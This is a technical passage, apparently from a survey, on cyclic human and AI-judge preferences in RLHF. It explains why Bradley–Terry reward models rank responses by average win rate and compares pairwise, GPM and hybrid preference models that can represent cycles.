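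For example, weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1 give preference probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.69 for A over C. With these probabilities, a panel of three judges has a 4.2% chance of producing a cycle, and a panel of 1,001 has a chance of less than one in a billion. This fall is compatible with the theorem for the Luce model because the theorem's constants depend on the number of judges. If the aim is to satisfy three particular people, their cycle is real and no reward model can represent their majority preferences, but if they are a sample from a larger population, the cycle may be only sampling error. The theorem implies that developers who collect a few labels per pair and many responses per prompt should expect cycles even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

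The limits on the weights exclude responses so poor that almost nobody would choose them, which makes more contests close. Excluding them may be reasonable for many samples from one good model. The assumption that everyone draws a ranking from the same distribution is less realistic, since people who share values tend to rank responses alike. Depending on the groups, this could make cycles more or less common than the theorem implies. Liu and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic.

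One cycle among hundreds of responses may not matter much either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats all three and is still clearly the best.

The first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues quotes a formula from Blin (1973) for the chance of a cycle in a very large group's preferences, 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). It gives 25% for three responses and 88% for five. The later version explains that Blin's model makes each response in a pair equally likely to win and does not require individuals to have consistent rankings. This extends the coin-flip calculation to more responses. If each person in a very large group instead has a consistent but random ranking of three responses, the chance of a cycle is only 8.8%.

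### Cycles in AI judgements

Researchers have tested AI judges for cycles more often than they have tested human annotators, because asking a model to compare every pair is cheap. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses to the AlpacaEval instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 models to judge responses from the UltraFeedback dataset.

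| Study | Judge | Rate of intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% |

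The studies count violations differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues exclude triples in which one response wins or loses both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison cannot create a cycle. If their rates are shares of the remaining triples, a judge choosing at random would have a violation rate of 50%, rather than the 25% expected across all triples. Tripathi and colleagues count every case in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, which could include ties between A and C. All of these judges are older than the best models of 2026.

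Xu and colleagues took the most care to remove noise. They set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its answers nearly deterministic, showed it each pair in both orders, queried each order twice and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were least common when at least one of the three models being compared clearly outperformed another, and most common when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was almost the same however similar the models were, and close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell good responses from bad and relied mostly on biases, such as favoring a response because of its position.

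Repeating queries to a nearly deterministic judge can confirm a cycle without showing that it reflects anything about quality. If the judge's verdicts are fixed but arbitrary, about a quarter of triples will be circular, and the same ones will be circular on every repeat. These cycles matter when the labels are used to train a policy, which has to cope with them, but they are not evidence of what people prefer.

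Xu and colleagues also measured how far the judge's preferences departed from the Bradley–Terry model when they were not circular. For each pair among three models, they predicted the judge's preference from the other two pairs and compared it with the actual preference. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average difference was 0.112 when the three models were clearly unequal and 0.122 when the top two were close, although the cycle rate was 3.98% in both cases. Counting cycles can therefore miss some departures from Bradley–Terry.

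The judgements contained no cycles among the 20 language models when averaged over all instructions. A few appeared when each pair was queried only once, with a random order of presentation. Cycles on individual prompts are a minority and can run in different directions, so averaging hides them. A consistent leaderboard is therefore little evidence that a judge's preferences are transitive on each prompt, and the reward model has to represent those per-prompt preferences.

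Experiments by Tripathi and colleagues suggest one reason AI judges' comparisons form cycles. They rewrote the losing response in a pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judges reversed their preference about 35% of the time when comparing the responses side by side, but only 9% of the time when scoring each response separately. A judge that decides one comparison by tone and another by accuracy can make circular choices, much as Tversky's participants did.

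Judges add to the problem by rarely declaring ties. Tripathi and colleagues also compared responses that followed instructions equally well. Separate scores were tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, but the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When judges must choose between equally good responses, their choices are arbitrary with respect to quality, and arbitrary choices produce many cycles.

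### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues asked whether noise around a single ranking could explain intransitive choices by language models. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

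For each triple, the researchers measured how far the observed preferences fell short of strong transitivity. They then compared the average shortfall with what a single ranking with random noise would produce. The observed shortfall was larger in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the violations remained when they fixed the prompt and the order of presentation. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

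This test detects violations of strong transitivity, which don't have to be cycles. Its result is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model as an account of these choices, but it doesn't give the share of triples that are circular.

The researchers propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues made much the same argument about people. In the mixture, the model picks ranking k with probability w_k and then chooses between items by that ranking's Bradley–Terry scores, with some chance α_k of choosing at random:

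P(x ≻ y) = Σ_k w_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(x) − r_k(y))].

To test whether the extra parameters were useful, Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to 80% of the pairs and predicted the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

On the moral dilemmas, the same analysis of human answers found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives at their expense, and the third, with 15%, fitted neither description. These answers came from many people, so the result is consistent with Condorcet's explanation, in which combining groups with different values produces inconsistent majority preferences.

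When a model has several rankings for a factual question, they are more likely to reflect confusion than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

The mixture doesn't explain all the violations of transitivity. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, it put nearly all its weight on one ranking, even though the transitivity test found violations that a single ranking can't explain. The method allowed at most five rankings, and in tests on artificial data it recovered five less reliably than four or fewer, so some estimates, such as 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, are uncertain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several rankings,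 and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

### What preference datasets cannot reveal

None of these studies measures how often human preferences among chatbot responses are circular, and most training sets can't be used to measure this. Anthropic's dialogue data have only one pair per dialogue, so they contain no complete triples. In the InstructGPT data, the pairs are taken from rankings, so pairs from the same ranking can't be circular, even if the same person would have made circular choices when shown two responses at a time.

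In other datasets, the rule that creates the labels makes cycles impossible. LFQA-HP-1M contains 1.3 million human preferences, but almost all of them come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Its main source treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. The winner always has the higher score, so these labels cannot form a cycle, even if readers' direct comparisons of the comments would. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for their AI judges.

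A direct measurement would require many independent labels on all three pairs of each triple. For preferences as strong as those in the three-response example, this takes about 200 labels per triple, most of them on B and C. The roughly 10,000 human annotations that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4 340B would be enough for about 50 such triples. Weaker cycles would need many more labels. If the preference in the closest pair were 0.55 instead of 0.6, that pair alone would need about 600.

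Several studies of methods for cyclic preferences avoid this expense by building cycles from separate ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Researchers can use these data to test whether a method handles cycles, but the cycle rate depends on how they combine the ratings. A judge who gives one overall verdict on each pair may weigh the attributes differently and produce more cycles or far fewer.

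## What a reward model learns from cyclic preferences

A developer can train a reward model on cyclic preferences. Training gives every response a score, and the scores look the same whether or not the preferences form a cycle. Scores learned from a cycle must be wrong about at least one pair, but they still follow a known voting rule. Which response scores highest depends on the mix of pairs in the data.

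### No scores reproduce a cycle

Suppose some scores did reproduce the three-response example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins more than half the time has the higher score, so

P(A ≻ B) = 0.9 requires r(A) > r(B),

P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 requires r(B) > r(C),

P(C ≻ A) = 0.7 requires r(C) > r(A).

Together these lines imply r(A) > r(A), which is impossible. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, derive the same contradiction from Condorcet's three voters. A larger network or more labels can't remove the contradiction. The proof also applies to DPO, because its implicit rewards are single scores too.

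### The fit ranks responses by average win rate

If every pair appears equally often and the scores can take any value, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every response y this gives

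average of P(y ≻ z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both averages run over the responses z that the data compare with y. The fitted scores therefore predict each response's average win rate exactly, even if they are wrong about every pair. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. The proof requires that a best fit with finite scores exists.

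Voting theorists call this average the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the equation before Bradley and Terry, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the ranking result for RLHF.

In the three-response example, A has an average win rate of 0.60, C of 0.55 and B of 0.35. The fitted scores are 0.69 for A, 0.55 for C and 0 for B, which lead to these predictions:

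| Pair | True preference probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| C over A | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Every prediction is too low by 0.23. The errors must be equal because they have to cancel in each response's average. The fitted order (A, C, B) contradicts two of the three preferences, while the order C, A, B would contradict only the weakest.

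With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the trained policy gives A 80% of the time and C 20%. As τ approaches zero, it gives only A, which loses to C 70% of the time. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to some other response more often than not, but one that always gave C would lose to B only 60% of the time.

When a cycle is perfectly balanced, as with Condorcet's three voters, the fitted model does not reflect it at all. Every average win rate is 0.5, so all the scores are equal and the model predicts a tie in every pair.

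Small changes in the population can then decide which response wins. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a balanced cycle when the groups are equal in size. If the first group shrinks to 32.3% of the population and the other two grow to 33.8% each, one response gains a slight lead. A policy that maximises reward alone then gives only that response, although about two thirds of people prefer one of the alternatives to it. If the first group grows slightly instead, the policy switches entirely to that alternative. A KL penalty makes the switch much less abrupt. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy in the first case would give the three responses about 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

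### The choice of pairs decides the winner

If the data contain only two of the three pairs in the example, the fit matches both of them exactly. Each score difference is then the logarithm of the odds in the recorded pair. Any of the three responses can come first:

| Pairs in the data | Fitted scores | First | Prediction for the missing pair | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A 2.60, B 0.41, C 0 | A | A beats C: 0.93 | 0.30 |
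| B–C and C–A | B 1.25, C 0.85, A 0 | B | B beats A: 0.78 | 0.10 |
| C–A and A–B | C 3.04, A 2.20, B 0 | C | C beats B: 0.95 | 0.40 |

The IPO loss produces the same three winners from the same data, with smaller gaps between the scores.

The winner can depend on how many labels each pair has, even when the data include all three pairs. A scores above C when the pairs have equal numbers of labels, but C overtakes A once the C–A pair has over 25% more labels than each of the others. A developer trying to determine whether A or C is better might well collect that many.

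More often, the mix of pairs follows from the model that writes the responses. Suppose both responses in a pair come independently from a sampling distribution μ. The fit then ranks responses by their average win rate against μ, counting a comparison between identical responses as a tie. In the example, A's average win rate minus C's is

0.7μ(B) − 0.2,

so A ranks above C only while B makes up more than 2/7 of the samples. A owes its lead to beating B. If the developer improves the sampling model so that it produces fewer copies of B, the weakest response on average, A can lose first place although nobody's preferences have changed. The three averages are equal only when A, B and C make up 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the samples, which is also the example's Nash policy, the mixture that no other policy beats more than half the time.

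Paraphrases have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of one answer, and that the number of versions can influence the scores. If a developer adds a paraphrase of C to the example and judges compare all four responses equally often, C moves into first place. Adding a paraphrase of A instead also puts C first, because C gains another opponent that it usually beats. The ranking changes even if judges see no difference between the paraphrases, because they also compare each one with the other responses.

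### What IPO returns

Because IPO maximises the average win rate directly, its solution has a simple form. Write w(y) for the average win rate of y against responses from μ:

w(y) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z), summed over all responses z.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives the best policy as

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z.

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the win rate in place of the reward. With uniform sampling and a uniform reference policy, the win rates in the example are 0.57 for A, 0.53 for C and 0.40 for B. At τ = 0.1, the IPO policy outputs A 52% of the time, C 38% and B 10%. The ranking is the same as the reward model's, but the policy is less extreme because the win rates are closer together than the Bradley–Terry scores.

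*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also shows that, with an even reference policy, no sampling distribution chosen in advance guarantees that IPO ranks a Condorcet winner first when there is one. For any distribution that includes every response, the paper constructs preferences among three responses for which IPO fails. In the example for an even distribution, the first response beats each of the others with probability 0.58, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the second beats the third with probability 0.92. IPO ranks the second response first because its large margin over the third raises its average win rate against the other two to 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the first.

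A sampling distribution suited to the preferences can correct the ranking. In this case, the Condorcet winner comes first if the third response makes up less than a fifth of the samples. More generally, sampling the Condorcet winner almost every time is enough. Its win rate is then close to 0.5, because it mostly faces copies of itself, and every other response has a win rate below 0.5. A developer who doesn't know the winner cannot choose this distribution directly. The paper suggests estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons, and argues that a good model already shifts the distribution in the right direction by producing better responses more often.

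The paper gives an example of four responses with a consistent majority order that no sampling distribution reproduces in full. For preferences with a cycle, it shows only that some sampling distribution favours every member of the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. In the three-response example, this group contains all three responses, so the result doesn't help to choose among them.

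Sampling better responses can also make the policy less varied. Suppose X beats Y with probability 0.7 and both nearly always beat a third, poor response. When the poor response makes up 90% of the samples, X and Y have almost the same average win rate, and at τ = 0.05 the policy gives X about twice as often as Y. When it makes up 10%, the policy gives X about 38 times as often, even though people's preferences between X and Y are the same in both cases.

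### From cycles to the case against reward models

Critics of reward models often cite cycles. Their argument, with its steps made explicit, runs as follows:

1. People's preferences among the responses to some prompts are circular.
2. No single score per response can reproduce circular preferences.
3. Fitting scores anyway resolves the conflict by average win rate, which depends on the responses in the data.
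4. This rule favours responses that a good method would not favour.
5. Another method can do better with the labels that developers are able to collect.
6. Developers should therefore not train policies on a single score.

The impossibility proof shows that scores cannot reproduce cyclic preferences, and the Borda result shows that under ideal conditions the reward model ranks responses by their average win rate instead. No one has measured how often human preferences are cyclic, and finding cycles in a few per cent of the triples labelled by an AI judge wouldn't show that reward models fail on most prompts. The claim that average win rate is a bad rule needs a separate argument about what the policy should do when people disagree.

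Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the record. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives as examples the type of annotator, the instructions for judging and the situation. Suppose 60% of users find a short answer slightly more convenient than a long one, while the other 40% cannot follow the short answer at all. The labels record only that the short answer wins 60% of the time, so the reward model ranks it first. If the developer wants to maximise the total benefit to users, the long answer may be better. Extra labels would not reveal this unless they also recorded who was judging or how strongly that person felt.

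*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the reward model's top choice differs from the majority's. Three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins six, so a reward model gives red the highest score. The paper calls this counterintuitive. There is also an argument for red, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability, and note the usual criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

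In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model must score the first response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that the reward model can represent, its scores must reproduce that ranking. They study reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, and they assume that each person's ranking also follows from some weighted sum of those features. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of other convex losses, can violate both requirements, even when every pair of responses appears equally often in the data.

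A reward model can contradict a preference that everyone shares. Suppose four responses have two features each: W (2, 1), X (1, 1), Y (0, 0) and Z (−0.001, 0.001). Sixty per cent of people give the features weights of 1 and 5, and rank the responses W, X, Z, Y. The rest use weights of −10 and 5, and rank them Z, Y, X, W. Everyone prefers Z to Y, but the best-fitting weights are about 0.20 and 0.10, which put Z just below Y. The fit balances the two groups' disagreements about the pairs that differ greatly, while Y and Z are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens it. The model could have produced the majority ranking by using the larger group's weights.

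Pareto optimality fails because the reward model is restricted to a few fixed features. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a Bradley–Terry fit with unrestricted scores is Pareto optimal. A large network has many features and adjusts them during training, so this flaw may matter less in practice. In their setting, replacing individual labels with majority votes restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They therefore design a rule that satisfies both, based on how many other responses each response beats by majority vote and restricted to rankings that respect unanimous preferences.

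*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* cautions that well-known results about voting do not apply directly to RLHF because the two settings differ. For example, an election ranks a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model also has to score text that no annotator has seen.

None of these examples contains a cycle. Condorcet consistency applies only when there is a majority winner, and pairwise majority consistency applies only when there is a consistent majority ranking. The three-response example has neither, so a reward model can favour A without violating either requirement. The examples without cycles are evidence against ranking by average win rate when preferences are transitive but don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. A critic who relies on cycles has to show separately what a policy should do when every response loses to some other response.

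### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails so many of these requirements. They argue that the failures depend on having several labels per pair, which developers rarely pay for. If exactly one person judges each pair of responses, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is proportional to the number of comparisons it won. A response that won all its comparisons gets the highest score, since no other response can also have won all of its comparisons. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then satisfy Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality can still fail, because if the labels for responses A, B and C form a cycle, the only person who compared A with B may have preferred A, but the fit gives A and B equal scores.

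This result concerns the winner in the labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. In the colour example, suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair. Red always beats green. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36, red does so with probability 0.40, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. The reward model reflects the labels each time, yet it ranks red first more often than blue. A network that learns from many similar prompts also averages over these random outcomes, which moves its ranking back towards the Borda ranking. The theorem also requires a label on every pair, whereas many datasets have only one pair per prompt.

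For developers who collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with the majority label before fitting the scores. The fit then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. It meets all the requirements if every judge has a complete, consistent ranking and the scores are unrestricted. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already use majority labels and treat disagreement as noise.

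Majority labels put blue first in the colour example, but they also treat a 51% majority like a unanimous one. When the majority labels form a consistent ranking, the best-fitting score gaps are infinite, which is the same problem that led to IPO. In the three-response example, each response beats exactly one other, so all three scores are equal. The fit no longer favours A, but it also ignores the difference between a preference of 0.9 and one of 0.6.

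Xiao and colleagues doubt that the aim should be to pick a winner. They suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy should give that response 60% of the time, so that the minority's preference also counts. They prove that a policy can match the preferences for every pair in this way only if those preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, so no policy can do this for the three-response example.

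### A score as an approximation

A more modest defence of reward models is that their scores are a useful approximation even though preferences sometimes form cycles. This defence is strongest when the cycles are weak. Suppose each response in a cycle of three beats the next with probability 0.52. A reward model that scores all three equally predicts 0.5 for each pair, so it is wrong by only 0.02, less than the margin of error from 1,000 labels. A policy that always gives one of these responses loses only 52% of the time, even against the response that beats it.

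The defence also has formal support when the preferences are strongly transitive but don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that IPO then ranks the responses correctly for every sampling distribution, apart from possible ties. If x ranks above y, strong transitivity means that x does at least as well as y against every opponent, so y can't have a higher average win rate than x against any mix of opponents. The same reasoning applies to Bradley–Terry fits when both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The win rates implied by the scores may still be wrong.

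Rare cycles matter less for average performance, but the average may hide prompts on which people are deeply divided. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* constructed test cases from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings by choosing an attribute at random for each pair of responses and comparing the two responses' ratings on that attribute. After filtering, the set contained 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, though these numbers depend on the random choice of attributes.

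Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can also turn a small error in the scores into a large one in the responses when the KL penalty is weak. In the three-response example, most people prefer C to A, but the fitted score for A is 0.14 higher, which gives A a predicted win rate of 53%. If the reference policy gives each response equally often, the trained policy gives A about 1.1 times as often as C at τ = 1, four times as often at τ = 0.1 and 16 times as often at τ = 0.05.

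## Preference models that can represent cycles, and filtering cycles out

A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle because it gives each response a single score. A developer who finds cycles in preference data can switch to a model that compares responses in pairs, or treat the cycles as labelling errors and remove them before training.

### Reading two responses at once

A pairwise preference model reads a prompt and two responses together. It outputs p(y, y′), the estimated probability that the first response, y, beats the second, y′. Developers train it by minimising the cross-entropy

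L(p) = −E[ℓ log p(y, y′) + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p(y, y′))],

where ℓ is 1 if the judge chose y and 0 if the judge chose y′. Bradley–Terry training uses the same loss but requires p(y, y′) to equal σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Without that requirement, the model is free to output 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for C over A.

Preference models that can represent cycles have no standard design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that joins the prompt and both responses into a single text and adds a classification layer. Munos and colleagues instead ask a language model which of two summaries is better, and read the preference from its output value for one arbitrarily chosen token.

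In both designs, the answer can depend on which response comes first, because a language model does not treat earlier and later text alike. Developers shuffle the order in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues say that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Querying both orders and averaging removes the asymmetry:

P̂(y ≻ y′) = ½[p(y, y′) + 1 − p(y′, y)].

Suppose the model gives y a 70% chance of winning when y comes first, and gives y′ a 45% chance when y′ comes first. The second estimate implies a 55% chance for y, so the average for y is 62.5%.

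Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 calls to a pairwise preference model, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders, while a reward model takes 16 calls. For 64 responses, the counts are 2,016, 4,032 and 64. Each pairwise call also processes two responses instead of one. The extra compute matters most for methods that generate many candidate answers and pick the best.

### Splitting preferences into scores and a cycle

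Preferences can contain both a ranking and a cycle, and the two are easiest to separate in log-odds. Write s(y, y′) for the logarithm of the odds that y beats y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is simply r(y) − r(y′). Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, start from a result in game theory, which splits any table of log-odds into two parts:

s(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′) + c(y, y′).

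The score f(y) is the average log-odds of y against all the responses in the table, counting y against itself as 0. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every response. This split is unique for a given set of equally weighted responses.

In the three-response example, A's score is (2.197 − 0.847)/3, or 0.45. B's score is −0.60 and C's is 0.15.

| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
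|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.197 | 1.047 | 1.150 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.745 | 1.150 |
| C over A | 0.847 | −0.303 | 1.150 |

The cyclic part is a third of the total log-odds around the loop. That total would be zero under Bradley–Terry. The cyclic part alone would make each response beat the next 76% of the time. Here it is large enough to outweigh the scores wherever the two conflict. If the scores were further apart, the same cyclic part would change how often each response wins without creating a cycle.

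The scores rank the responses in the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit (A, C, B), but the gaps differ because the fit matches average win rates, whereas the split averages log-odds, which give more weight to near-unanimous preferences. As with the fit, the ranking can change with the mix of responses. For example, adding two paraphrases of C puts C first.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed their General Preference Model (GPM) to represent cycles without reading every pair. The model reads each response once, together with the prompt, and turns it into a short list of numbers called an embedding. In the simplest version, an embedding has two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds are

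s(y, y′) = ab′ − a′b.

This product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses changes only its sign. The predicted preference therefore doesn't depend on which response comes first, and a response always ties with itself. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a − a′, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The embeddings can represent cycles because they can be drawn as arrows on a plane. A response beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, so three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. The embeddings (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.18, −0.85) for C reproduce the three-response example almost exactly.

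Larger versions add up several such products, each with its own pair of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per response are enough to represent any table of log-odds among n responses. Their experiments use two to eight numbers per response.

The main version of GPM scales every embedding to length 1 to keep training stable. A separate component uses the prompt to compute a weight for each pair of numbers. With only two numbers per response, this version can't represent the three-response example. Arrows of equal length can produce a cycle of three only if none of the log-odds exceeds the sum of the other two, and 2.197 is more than 0.405 + 0.847. Four numbers are enough, because some of each arrow's length can go into a second pair of numbers with a weight of zero.

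Comparing 16 responses with GPM takes 16 passes through the network and 120 products of short vectors, one for each pair. The products take very little compute, so GPM needs only slightly more than a reward model.

### Testing GPM on artificial cycles and ordinary comparisons

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings of each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from one pair to the next. The ratings for a prompt about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center show how this works:

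| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

Response X beats Y on honesty, Y beats Z on truthfulness, and Z beats X on helpfulness. The average ratings rank Z first, X second and Y third, so they contain no cycle. Zhang and colleagues argue that people could still have cyclic preferences among these responses without changing criteria, but they give possible reasons for each preference rather than votes.

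Zhang and colleagues made four datasets of this kind, with 216 to 363 instances each, and trained both types of model from Gemma-2B, a small open language model. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on every dataset. The Bradley–Terry model scored 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others. No set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry model was close to its maximum of 66.7% on three of the datasets, although Zhang and colleagues compare its performance to random guessing.

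The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same datasets, in which every triple is cyclic, so GPM may have learned to complete every triple as a cycle. The result shows that GPM can fit cycles, but not that it can identify which new prompts have cyclic preferences.

On RewardBench, GPM averaged 82.3% with Gemma-2B, compared with 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Both kinds of model learned from about 80,000 ordinary comparisons. When Huang and colleagues repeated the Gemma-2B experiment, GPM's advantage shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2. Their two-number GPM scored 81.0%, close to the original 80.3%, but their Bradley–Terry model scored 79.8% instead of 74.9%. Most of the original Gemma-2B gain therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

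RewardBench is also a poor test of whether a model can represent cycles. Each item is a separate pair with a known better response, so a reward model could in principle get every item right. GPM's remaining advantage may come from its more flexible output layer.

### Giving the ranking its own score

A two-number GPM cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. If one response beats several others, the arrows of those others must all lie within the same half-circle, and the arrows of a cycle never do. Such cases may be common in practice, for example when three flawed answers form a cycle and a fourth is clearly better than all of them.

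Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) avoids this problem by adding an ordinary reward to the GPM product:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + g(y, y′),

where g is the product of the two embeddings. One language model supplies both parts through separate output layers, so each response still needs only one pass. The excellent fourth answer can get a high reward while the embeddings represent the cycle among the others.

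Huang and colleagues claim that a GPM of any fixed size will fail to represent some cycle with a dominant response, meaning one that beats every response in the cycle. Their proof doesn't establish this for models that use four or more numbers per response. It spreads the cycle identically across all the pairs of numbers, but the same cycle also fits in one pair, which leaves another free to represent the dominant response.

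For a direct test, they again used the UltraFeedback ratings, this time to build groups of four responses in which one beats the other three and those three form a cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, and rose further when they learned the cycle. HRC learned to recognise the dominant response sooner than a four-number GPM and reached a higher final accuracy, while a two-number GPM never learned the cycle. As in the earlier GPM tests, these cycles come from changing the criterion between pairs.

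The main comparison on ordinary data uses RewardBench 2, a harder test in which most items ask a model to pick the best of four responses. The average scores were as follows, with the size of each embedding in brackets:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM (2) | GPM (4) | HRC (2) | HRC (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 70.7% |

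HRC came first with both base models, but with Llama it led Bradley–Terry by only 0.85 points. Small design changes had effects of about the same size. Removing the requirement that embeddings have length 1 lowered the smaller Llama version's score by 0.97 points and raised the larger one's by 0.58. On mathematics with Llama, Bradley–Terry scored 64.5%, while neither HRC version scored above 61.2%.

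Huang and colleagues emphasize the "Ties" section, which tests whether a model can separate several acceptable answers from wrong ones without strongly favouring one of the acceptable answers. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% there and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. All the reported scores for this section are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be one item.

The trained model also doesn't fully separate the ranking from the cycles. The embedding product is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero. In one Gemma-2B version, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the embeddings contained some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't treat the reward r as the model's overall ranking, or the size of g as a measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

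### Keeping Bradley–Terry and improving the labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the Bradley–Terry model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and concentrated on the data. They started with 40 million preference pairs, largely from public sources, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a curated set of 26 million.

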